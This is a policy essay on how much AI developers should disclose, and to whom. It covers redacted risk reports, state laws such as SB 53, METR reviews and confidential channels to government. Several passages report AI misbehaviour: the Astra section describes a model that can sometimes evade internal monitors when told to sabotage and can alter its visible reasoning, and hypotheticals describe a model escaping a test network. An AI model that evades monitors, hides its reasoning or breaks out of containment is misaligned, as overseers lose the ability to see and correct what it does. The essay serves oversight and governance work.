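The categories are a good checklist for an auditor but a rough guide to secrecy, because sensitivity varies a lot within each. Homewood and colleagues rate ordinary access to a model through its public interface as public, although it is technical information. They rate board minutes, which are structural, as more confidential than internal reports of experiments and incidents, which are procedural. They give evaluation results their highest confidentiality rating, yet developers publish many scores. That rating makes sense for complete results that contain hazardous answers, but much less for a percentage score. So each item still has to be checked against the three questions and assigned a level.

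Giving auditors access can also change the information they find. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff who know auditors will read their messages may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record. An auditor could then learn less from demanding every message than from holding a few private interviews.

### Who should see what

Existing schemes already sort information by audience. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending details of how developers build and deploy models only to governments. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute information of their own. The EU's *Model Documentation Form*, part of the Code of Practice, marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies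 that build on the model. Those companies receive their items without asking, but the authorities receive theirs only after the AI Office makes a request that states its legal basis and purpose.

The next table applies the three questions to nine kinds of information. Its entries are judgements, and many go further than any current law.

| Item | Public and legislators | Executive agencies | Regulators | Auditors |
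|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Who can use the model | Access for testing, without a copy | Evidence that the protection works | Access on the developer's machines, without a copy |
| Training methods | Broad type, and any change that affects safety | Effects on dangerous capabilities | General description, and the full method if a decision depends on it | The method behind each safety claim |
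| Security architecture | Security level, and who checked it | Design, where government experts help defend it | Audit findings | Full design, and permission to attack it |
| Dangerous-capability scores | Scores, and how the tests worked | The same, before release | The same, with any tests the developer left out | Raw results |
| Hazardous test details | A third party's statement on the tests | Everything, for cleared specialists only | The specialists' conclusions | Everything, for qualified specialists only |
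| Compute use | Rough totals | Large training runs, planned and current | Training compute and energy use | Division between internal and public models |
| Incidents | What happened, with technical details after repairs | Immediate warning, with technical details | Full report, with causes | Logs and interviews |
| Safety plans | The plan, without details that help attackers | The full plan | The full plan | The full plan, and evidence that staff follow it |
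| Measures of AI-automated research | Main measure and its trend | Detailed measures and forecasts | How the developer measures it | Underlying data |

Legislators share a column with the public because they seldom need technical detail, and they can get it in a closed briefing when they do. Courts have no column because their needs depend on the dispute. A judge can order a party to produce almost any of these items and keep the sensitive ones under seal.

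The columns also don't show differences between bodies of the same kind. Winter and Bullock think that US state governments generally lack the capacity to handle detailed reports securely or make much use of them. If they are right, a state regulator has a higher *p* and a lower *V* than a well-equipped federal one, and should receive less of the same material.

Intuition is most likely to go wrong in the security architecture row. In the 19th century Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing about military communications, argued that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about its design. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) traces the modern practice of open security design back to him. On that principle, a developer could publish how it protects its weights and keep only passwords and keys secret. Gomez and colleagues are more cautious, because attackers who understand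 a safeguard can target it. They and Kerckhoffs can both be right, because he described how a good system should behave, and developers at about SL3 don't yet have one that would withstand a leading intelligence service. Until they do, publishing the full design would help attackers more than the public. But a developer that says its security would fail if people knew how it worked has admitted a weakness that an auditor should examine.

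Compute is an easier case because a total reveals little about how a developer trained its model. The EU form covers the computing power used in training and the energy used in training and operation, according to a summary of the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* by the law firm AKD. The division of computing power between internal and public models is more revealing than the total, so the table reserves it for auditors, who would need it to check a claim that internal models do little of the company's research.

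Measures of automated research matter to everyone because they provide warning of how fast the next models may arrive. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released to outsiders that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This disclosure gives rivals hardly anything they can use. A list of the research tasks the model performs best would help rivals much more, and it would do little to help the public make decisions.

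### When a trade secret is also evidence of risk

The table works less well for training methods, because an overseer may need to know the same detail a rival wants to copy. The clearest recent example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

Most advanced models reason in text. The model passes each token through a stack of layers, writes down an intermediate step, and reads it back in before writing the next one. Developers monitor this text, called the chain of thought, for signs that a model is about to do something unauthorised. Kahn (2026) explained in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* that part of Astra instead uses "recurrent depth", also called a looped transformer, in which a block of layers feeds its output back into itself several times. Each pass is a further step of reasoning, but it leaves no text to read.

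OpenAI had good commercial reasons to do this. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Hiding part of the reasoning also makes a model harder to copy through distillation, which American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing to their models. But the same feature leaves a monitor less to read.

The public first heard of it from the news site The Information. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible, and promised more details later. As Constantin noted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report this kind of change.

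OpenAI did publish results in its *Safety overview* (2026), which states that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. It also states that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports from the system card that, for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions to alter its visible reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI considers a high figure undesirable because a model that can control what it writes down can also leave things out.

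A customer can judge from these results how far to trust the monitoring, but a regulator deciding whether to restrict looped transformers also needs to know what caused the decline, which the results don't show. Pachocki expected monitoring to get harder for reasons that don't depend on the architecture. If he is right, a restriction would make models more expensive and no easier to monitor. To check, the regulator would need the method, or a comparison of Astra with a similar model without loops.

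Results for one model are also weak evidence about the next. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who pointed out that OpenAI's statement was consistent with a "dial" that the company had set low and could easily turn up. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further.

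Disclosure at the first level of detail would probably do OpenAI little harm, because the idea was already public. About two months earlier, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, had described a small looped transformer called Nanbeige4.2-3B. It runs the same 22 layers twice, so it behaves like a 44-layer model without needing twice the weights. Rivals did learn that OpenAI thought the idea worth using in its best model. The valuable secrets would be how OpenAI trained such a model at full scale, how many loops it uses and where. But a regulator worried about Greenblatt's dial would also have to ask about the number of loops.

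A well-chosen measure could reduce the conflict between secrecy and oversight. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes measuring the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without writing anything readable. Anyone who knows the architecture, the training recipe and the planned settings can calculate this number before training starts. A developer could publish it and keep the rest of the design secret. Because the number depends on the settings, the developer should also publish the highest value the model could reach, so that overseers know how far a change in settings could raise it. Redwood Research presents the measure as a complement to tests of monitorability, not a replacement for them. A few people outside the company would still have to see the architecture to confirm that the number was right.

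Advanced alignment techniques are another case like Astra's architecture. Kolt and colleagues concede that their categories overlap, and give these techniques as an example. Such a technique is a safeguard, which they would share with independent experts and other developers, but it is also a way of building a more capable model, which they would share only with governments. They illustrate the boundary with examples and don't try to define it.

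A better definition wouldn't help when the same detail matters to both rivals and regulators. A sorting rule can separate two facts, or a fact from a detail the overseer doesn't need, but it can't separate two uses of one detail. For example, the number of loops affects how well the model reasons without text, which makes it both valuable to a rival and important to a regulator. Less detailed versions reduce the number of hard cases, but in those that remain, someone has to choose between risking the secret and leaving a gap in oversight.

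### Who should decide the hard cases

At present the developer usually decides what stays secret. It has to make the first judgement, since nobody else knows what it knows, but it shouldn't make the final one. It gains from keeping its methods secret, and other people bear much of the risk if the model can't be monitored. It can also decide, after information has been shared, that the information was secret. Around the start of October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*. Two of them said the company had objected to how they communicated with METR or other outside safety groups. One of the two said OpenAI had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The third said OpenAI had cited her access to an executive's email. All three appear to have been concerned about keeping models'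 reasoning readable. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and other employees now have to guess what they may say to an evaluator.

Auditors understand the material better than most officials do, but Homewood and colleagues note that they want to keep large clients, which could make them too lenient. An auditor whose contract depends on the developer is in a weak position to insist on seeing the developer's most valuable method. Kolt and colleagues say that a government recipient should have good information security, technical competence, independence, and the authority and resources to act. They admit that governments would have to develop this combination.

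The best arrangement is probably for the developer to propose what to withhold and give a reason for each item. A small group of specialists whom the developer had neither chosen nor paid would then examine the withheld material itself, because nobody can tell whether a summary is good enough by reading only the summary. A regulator, advised by the specialists, would settle disputes, and either side could appeal to a court in closed session.

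The regulator would also need a default for close cases, which should depend on what a leak would do. If the secret is a recipe for a weapon, a leak could kill people and nobody could undo it, so the recipe should stay with a handful of cleared specialists, even if other overseers must then rely on their word. If the secret is commercial and affects whether people can monitor a model, at least one outside body with the power to act should see the method. The company would lose part of its lead in a leak, but it could survive that loss, and a court could partly compensate it.

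Neither the United States nor the EU quite has this arrangement. CAISI depends on developers' cooperation because it tests models under voluntary agreements. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because it can request items on the documentation form. In the copy published by Dastra, a compliance-software company, the form requires a "general description" of the training process, including techniques and key design choices. A developer would plausibly have to disclose that its model loops, but could argue that a general description need not include the number of loops.

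## Public reports with redactions

A developer can write a full report for auditors or regulators and publish a copy with the sensitive passages removed. Ideally, the developer also explains in the public copy what kind of information was removed and why.

### From draft to published copy

Anthropic, for example, publishes a Risk Report every three to six months under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. The policy is the company's own set of rules for managing catastrophic risk. Each report covers the ways Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about each threat, the safeguards, and the company's past decisions. Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads it as a plan rather than a set of commitments.

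Company staff write the reports. Four Anthropic researchers wrote the first one, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), and two colleagues reviewed it. The researchers found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 would act on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe.

The company then decides which passages to remove. Outside reviewers can usually read the full text only if the company invites them, and version 3 of the policy commits the company only to "work towards a practice of" seeking thorough public reviews. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, can also request a review. It had not requested one for the August 2026 report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

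Anthropic writes the report, chooses and explains the redactions, and largely decides who may check them. A wrongful redaction is discovered only if a reader of the unredacted report objects, a regulator obtains that version, an employee reports the problem, or a later event exposes it.

### What three state laws require

State laws now restrict some of these choices. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amended act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. Latham & Watkins (2026) note that SB 315's most unusual requirement, an annual audit by an independent third party, starts a year later. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

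All three laws require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which sets out how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. California and New York also require a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. A small developer's report needs only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role outsiders played. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card can serve as the report in California.

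The table compares the redaction rules. The Illinois column covers only audit reports and relies on *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which the law firm McDermott wrote before the governor signed the bill.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315, audit reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer publishes | Safety framework, and a transparency report for each new model | The same | The report, and a summary of its findings, within 30 days |
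| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | The same | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public and national security |
| Duty to explain | Describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | Describe the character of each redaction and justify it | None that McDermott lists |
| How long the developer keeps the original | Five years | Five years | As long as the model is in use, plus five years |

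In California and New York, a redaction must be "necessary" for one of the listed purposes, but the developer makes the first judgement of what is necessary. *California SB 53* (2025) also requires the developer to explain a redaction, but only as far as the concerns behind it permit. This exception is sensible because a full explanation can reveal what was redacted, but it also lets a developer be vague.

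None of the three laws automatically sends the state the original of a published document. In Illinois, the attorney general and the emergency management agency receive the audit report with the same kinds of passages removed as in the public copy. An attorney general who suspected a wrongful redaction would probably have to demand the original with a subpoena or in a lawsuit. The duty to keep originals is therefore important, because without it a developer could delete the evidence before anyone asked for it. (Some information reaches states by a separate, confidential route. California's incident reports, for example, are exempt from its Public Records Act, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains.)

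A federal law could still override all three. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Congress was still arguing in November 2026 over what to require of AI developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois can designate federal rules at least as strict as its own, and a developer that follows them then satisfies the matching state duties on incident reports, risk mitigation and audits.

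### Two passages, one excuse

The grounds for redaction are reasonable, but they are also broad. Suppose a developer's full report contains two passages, both invented here. One describes a security weakness:

> A maintenance account on the server that stores our model weights still accepts a password alone. A contractor who obtained the password could copy the weights. We expect to close the account in March.

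The other describes a missed safety test:

> We released the model before finishing our planned test of whether it helps novices grow dangerous viruses. We had completed two of the five parts.

The cybersecurity ground for redaction clearly covers the passage about the account, because a thief could learn from it what to attack, how, and by when. The public safety ground covers it too, because a thief who stole the weights could run the model without safeguards. The trade secret ground is weaker because, although the weights are a trade secret, a forgotten account has no commercial value.

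The public would lose little if the developer replaced this passage with a sentence saying that it had found a weakness in how it protects the weights and was fixing it. After March, most of the reason for secrecy would be gone. SB 53 does not require the developer to restore the passage then, although it could easily do so in its next report.

The passage about the virus test is different because overseers need it and adversaries gain little from it. A regulator needs to know that the developer skipped part of a planned test to judge whether it followed its own framework. Someone who wants to grow a virus learns only that nobody has finished checking whether the model would help. That might encourage them to try the model, but it teaches them nothing about viruses.

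The developer could still find a ground for removing it:

- **Public safety:** the passage shows malicious users where nobody knows the model's limits.
- **Trade secrets:** the five-part test is an unpublished method that cost money to develop.
- **National security:** a hostile state could use a dangerous virus as a weapon.

Any of these reasons might justify hiding a detail, such as which viruses the test covered, but none justifies hiding the fact that the company released the model before it finished the test.

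Requiring a developer to explain its redactions might not expose an improper one. For both redactions, the developer could write, "We have removed a description of a weakness in our safeguards that malicious people could exploit." That would be true of the maintenance account and arguably true of the missed test, so a reader couldn't tell which redaction hid which.

California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the public copy falsely claimed that the developer had completed all its planned tests, the attorney general could sue. But a careful developer would write, truthfully, that "the tests we have completed found no serious danger". The attorney general might argue that this sentence misleads readers by leaving out the unfinished testing, but would first have to find out about it.

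In a better notice, the developer would answer the same three questions about each redaction: which ground applies, whether the report's conclusion depends on the missing passage, and whether the passage records a departure from the developer's own framework. It could answer the last two with a yes or no, which would reveal nothing useful to a thief. The developer could still lie, but it is much easier to prove that a "no" is false than that a vague description is misleading, and staff who know the truth may be less willing to sign a false answer.

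### What outside readers found

Readers can't verify from a notice that a redaction is fair, so it helps if an independent reviewer reads the full text and publishes an opinion of what the developer removed. METR has done this for several of Anthropic's risk reports.

METR saw drafts of the pilot report with and without redactions and asked for more evidence, which Anthropic supplied in writing and in conversation. METR (2025) found the redactions "justified on balance", partly because of the reasons Anthropic had given publicly. Readers could not check this themselves, but they had the opinion of a reviewer who had seen the missing text, which is worth much more than the company's own assurance.

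METR's next review, of a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or its developer, again started from the full text. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reports that this text included five passages missing from the public copy, and that METR also received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer can examine all five passages, so a developer that redacts sparingly is also easier to check.

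That review came in two versions, one assessing the report as Anthropic had written it on 11 February and the other assessing a revision Anthropic shared on 3 March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but thought further analysis would improve the report in places. Reviewing a report while the developer is still revising it can improve the report, but it also makes the reviewer something of an adviser. METR dealt with this by publishing both versions and listing the differences between them.

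METR has criticized the contents of Anthropic's reports more than the redactions. In May 2026, it reviewed the February Risk Report's section on automated research, which considers the danger that AI models will take over the work of developing AI. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the published evidence did not adequately support that conclusion (METR, 2026).

The August 2026 report is the most revealing case because people can now compare the claims in its public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed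 this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording accurately stated Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to two and how uncertain the company was. Both matter to anyone deciding how urgently to act. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models in the report posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

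It's hard to see which ground for redaction would cover the missing sentence. Anthropic can reasonably hide how it achieved the speed-up, since rivals could copy its methods. But the words "roughly two" would have revealed no method, and a rival who has read that the factor is below two gains almost nothing from learning that it might be slightly above. The public probably learned of the difference only because a reader had seen both versions.

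### How independent the reader is

METR could report this only because Anthropic let it. Anthropic could also veto publication of METR's review of another part of the August report, or redact any passage in it. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight, since they had only the internal report to go on.

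For the review of the automated research section, METR had much more non-public data, and it had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted the review and whether the review's findings depended on the redacted material. That right matters because, if Anthropic had a veto that nobody could mention, readers of a favourable review couldn't tell whether METR had approved the report or Anthropic had blocked a less favourable verdict.

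Mother Jones reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic when it relies on the company's cooperation. No company has to let METR in, and a reviewer that is too harsh may not be invited back. METR criticised the evidence in May and the threshold judgement in November and still got more access over the year, which counts against the simplest version of this worry. But the public sees only the reviews that companies agreed to, and a developer with something serious to hide need not ask for one.

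Letting outside reviewers read the redacted passages also increases the number of people who could leak them. METR's *Updates* page records two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems, but METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A handful of redacted passages needs less protection than access to a developer's internal systems, so the added risk is probably small, but a developer can reasonably ask how a reviewer will store them.

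Illinois's audit rule will partly solve the problem of voluntary access. From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor, who will write the report before the developer removes anything from it. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, though, and McDermott does not mention any duty on the auditor to comment on the redactions. The state could fix this by requiring the auditor to publish one sentence on whether each redaction is fair and whether it affects the audit's conclusions.

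Legislators can also subpoena the original. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for its full evidence on how fast AI is speeding up its research. He was writing about a separate METR assessment, from which Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A subpoena would apply even to a developer that had refused every outside reviewer, but a congressional committee would have to care enough to issue one.

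### What nobody wrote down

An outside reader who compares the full text with the public copy can see what the developer cut, but the comparison won't reveal information that was never in the full text.

Anthropic's February 2026 report had such a gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons were not working on the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate the answers. A setting meant only for Anthropic's own staff had switched off the filters and the logs. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, about 50,000 contractors and 133 million conversations passed through these platforms. The February report did not treat the platforms as a source of risk because Anthropic did not yet know about the problem, so reading the full version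 would not have revealed it to METR.

Anthropic disclosed the failure in its August report. It had used another of its models to search all the conversations and found 1,197 suspicious ones, but no clearly malicious use. Anthropic admitted that finding the failure made other unknown problems more likely. This is a good example of how to publish a security weakness, because Anthropic described how the failure happened and how large it was once the description could no longer help anyone exploit it.

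The same report also seems to have left out an incident that Anthropic did know about. Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model internal documents and had it assess how honest the report was. The model wrote that the report was mostly candid, but that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified and that the most informative incident was missing. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it.

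A developer's own model is not an independent reader, since the company trains it and chooses which documents it gets. But companies rarely invent criticism of themselves, so the objection is probably sound. Readers now know that Anthropic omitted an important incident, but not what happened. The duty to describe and justify redactions may not help them, because a developer can leave an incident out while drafting, and then there is nothing to redact.

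Developers withhold far more by omission than by redaction. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on 100 indicators, gives a rough idea of how much they leave out. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may reflect new indicators and newly included companies, so it doesn't prove that any one developer became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use their models after release.

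A high score also doesn't show that a model is safe. Developers may have good reason to keep some of the missing facts secret, such as details of training methods. But they need no legal ground to withhold them, because the transparency reports that California and New York require cover only catastrophic risk and a few basic facts about each model. A developer can therefore leave out most of what the index measures without redacting anything.

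Legislators could make omissions easier to notice by specifying in advance what a report must contain. For example, they could require a developer to list every test that its safety framework calls for and mark each one as complete, partly complete or not done. The missed virus test would then have its own line. The developer could still redact the name of the virus, but it would have to either admit that three of the five parts were unfinished or make a false statement that an auditor could check.

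## Confidential channels from developers to government

A law can require a developer to disclose publicly that it hasn't finished a virus test. Officials deciding whether to delay the model may also need to know which viruses the test covers and the results so far. The developer is right not to publish those details, but it can share them through a confidential channel, an arrangement for giving the government sensitive information without making it public.

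A complete channel has six parts:

- a legal basis for handing the material over, such as a statute, an order or a voluntary agreement
- an exemption from public-records laws, so that a rival can't simply ask for the material
- limits on how officials may use it and whom they may pass it to
- staff with security clearances, if the material is classified or similarly dangerous
- secure rooms or computer systems
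- a rule on when the government must return or destroy it

A channel can have most of these safeguards and still fail. An agency with cleared staff and locked rooms, but no limits on how it uses reports, could pass a developer's report to another department that is in a lawsuit with the developer.

### What US law protects

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency. Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when the company normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court rejected an older test under which release also had to threaten substantial competitive harm. Most of what a developer would send CAISI should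 qualify for this exemption.

Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. The company can't sue under the Act, but it can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing the secrets unlawfully.

Neither law does much to stop one part of the government from using a company's report against it, but the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 does more. It lets a company voluntarily send the Department of Homeland Security information about the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and computer networks, and claim protection for it. If the department accepts the claim, the report becomes Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII). Public-records laws then don't apply to it, regulators can't use it to bring a case, and nobody can use it directly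 in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent if the company sent it in good faith. Congress and criminal investigators can still see it.

Suppose a developer reports to CAISI that one of its models broke out of a test network through a flaw in software that power companies also use. A journalist who requests the report will probably not get it, because of FOIA's Exemption 4. A congressional committee can still demand it, because FOIA doesn't let agencies withhold information from Congress. A regulator elsewhere in the government might obtain the report and open a case. If the report were PCII, the regulator would have to build the case from other evidence, such as the logs of a power company that the model had attacked.

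This is a sensible compromise because it protects the report without excusing whatever the developer did. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so a report that goes only to CAISI doesn't get the protection. And much of what a developer knows, such as the results of a virus test, has little to do with infrastructure security.

### What happened when banks confided in their supervisors

Banks have given confidential information to the US government on a large scale for decades. Examiners from the Federal Reserve and other agencies read banks' loan files and internal reports, and some examiners work full time on a single large bank. They give each bank a confidential rating, which even the bank may not publish because the findings belong to the agency. FOIA has a separate exemption for these findings. A bank can also show examiners its lawyers' advice without losing the right to withhold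 it from opponents in court.

Secrecy is justified in these channels because a report of weak security could attract thieves to an AI developer, just as rumours that a bank is weak can cause a run on it. Banks are also frank with examiners because examiners can demand the records they want.

Examiners still failed to prevent the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. By then the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors were slow to see how serious the problems were and didn't do enough to make the bank fix the ones they did see. Depositors couldn't press for faster action because they didn't know about the warnings.

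Confidential information has also leaked from bank supervisors. In 2016 the Federal Reserve fined Goldman Sachs $36.3 million for misusing confidential supervisory information, after an employee who used to work at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York obtained documents from a former colleague there. In April 2025 another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, told Congress that hackers had accessed emails containing highly sensitive information about banks' finances. The hackers had reportedly been reading its email for more than a year, and some large banks temporarily stopped sending the regulator information electronically.

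The leaks are a reason to send regulators less material and store it more securely. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, its supervisors had the information they needed but didn't act on it firmly enough. A confidential channel therefore also needs someone, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee, who can later check what officials did with the information.

### From request to result at CAISI

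CAISI can't demand records the way a bank examiner can. Its first agreements were with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. CAISI was then called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks (The Decoder, *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*).

Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the first models to go through a test of this kind. Before releasing it in October 2024, Anthropic gave access to the US institute and UK AISI, and both institutes tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development. It solved 32.5% of the 40 public hacking exercises set by the US institute, slightly fewer than the best comparison model, which solved 35%. Both institutes also tried to get around its safeguards, and usually succeeded. They gave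 Anthropic their findings before the release and published a joint report about four weeks after it.

Anthropic was free to release the model anyway, and it did. The release was probably harmless, since the model was no better at hacking than others already on sale. The same finding about a model like Mythos would be alarming, but CAISI would still have no power of its own to stop the release. When the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, the Commerce Department had to use export controls.

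On 5 May 2026 CAISI extended the arrangement to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency NIST, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. Evaluators from other agencies may join in, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased advanced models.

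The developer can then improve the product, though it doesn't have to. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with other weaknesses to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Publishing the flaws before they were fixed would have put users at risk, so this was a good use of a confidential channel. But CAISI's announcement gives only the number of evaluations, so outsiders can't tell how often developers fixed what CAISI found.

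The arrangement also depends heavily on who is in office. In May 2026 CAISI had no permanent legal standing, and bills to provide it had not passed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. One director, Collin Burns, had lost the job after four days because White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. President Trump told agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and by late November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (NIST). Its duties include opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Developers may find it easier to confide in an agency that is partly their advocate, but such an agency may also be reluctant to report that their products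 are dangerous.

### Britain's weaker channel and Europe's stronger one

UK AISI also relies on voluntary agreements. It is part of a government department, so Britain's Freedom of Information Act applies to it. The Act exempts information that someone outside government supplied in confidence, if the supplier could sue for breach of confidence over its disclosure. It also exempts information whose disclosure would cause commercial harm, but officials must weigh that harm against the public interest.

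British law protects developers' secrets reasonably well but doesn't oblige developers to share them. After the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to let US authorities test new models first, UK AISI had no power to insist. ITPro noted that Anthropic had declined for the second time in about a month to submit a model.

The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers. Under the AI Act it can require a developer to provide documents and information. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on developers that refuse. That month it sent developers requests about their security practices, and the answers would also be useful to anyone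 trying to steal from them.

The AI Act therefore also binds officials, who may request only data strictly necessary for their task and must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it. The EU's public-access rules let institutions withhold documents whose release would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in releasing them. On paper this is the most complete of the channels, but the AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only a few months.

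### Sharing, reporting and responding

Governments can learn what a model can do from pre-release tests, but they also need to hear when something has gone wrong. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues that people confuse three activities. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange that helps everyone prevent future harm. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a set definition. Incident response is urgent action to contain the damage.

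If a model escapes a test network and gets into a hospital's computers, the developer should phone the hospital at once, without waiting to write a formal report, so that its staff can shut the model out. A few days later, the developer should tell the authorities what happened. Over the next months, it should explain to other developers how the model escaped, so that they can check their own networks. It can leave out the hospital's name, since they don't need it.

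The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed purposes that make AI safer or more secure. A company that learns of a rival's weakness can fix the same weakness in its own models, but can't use the information to build a better product. So far only the member companies take part, though the Forum says it is exploring how to share information with governments.

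The Forum warns that companies will say less if sharing might lead to penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage, so it wants precise definitions of reportable incidents and voluntary channels for near misses. It represents the companies that would have to report, which gives it an interest in keeping the list of reportable incidents short. But its argument about near misses is sound, and experience in aviation supports it. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally can't use these reports to punish them. Pilots can be honest partly because NASA doesn't issue or revoke their licences. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

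### California's reporting law and the Hugging Face breach

California's SB 53 set up two confidential channels to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Large frontier developers send it regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents.

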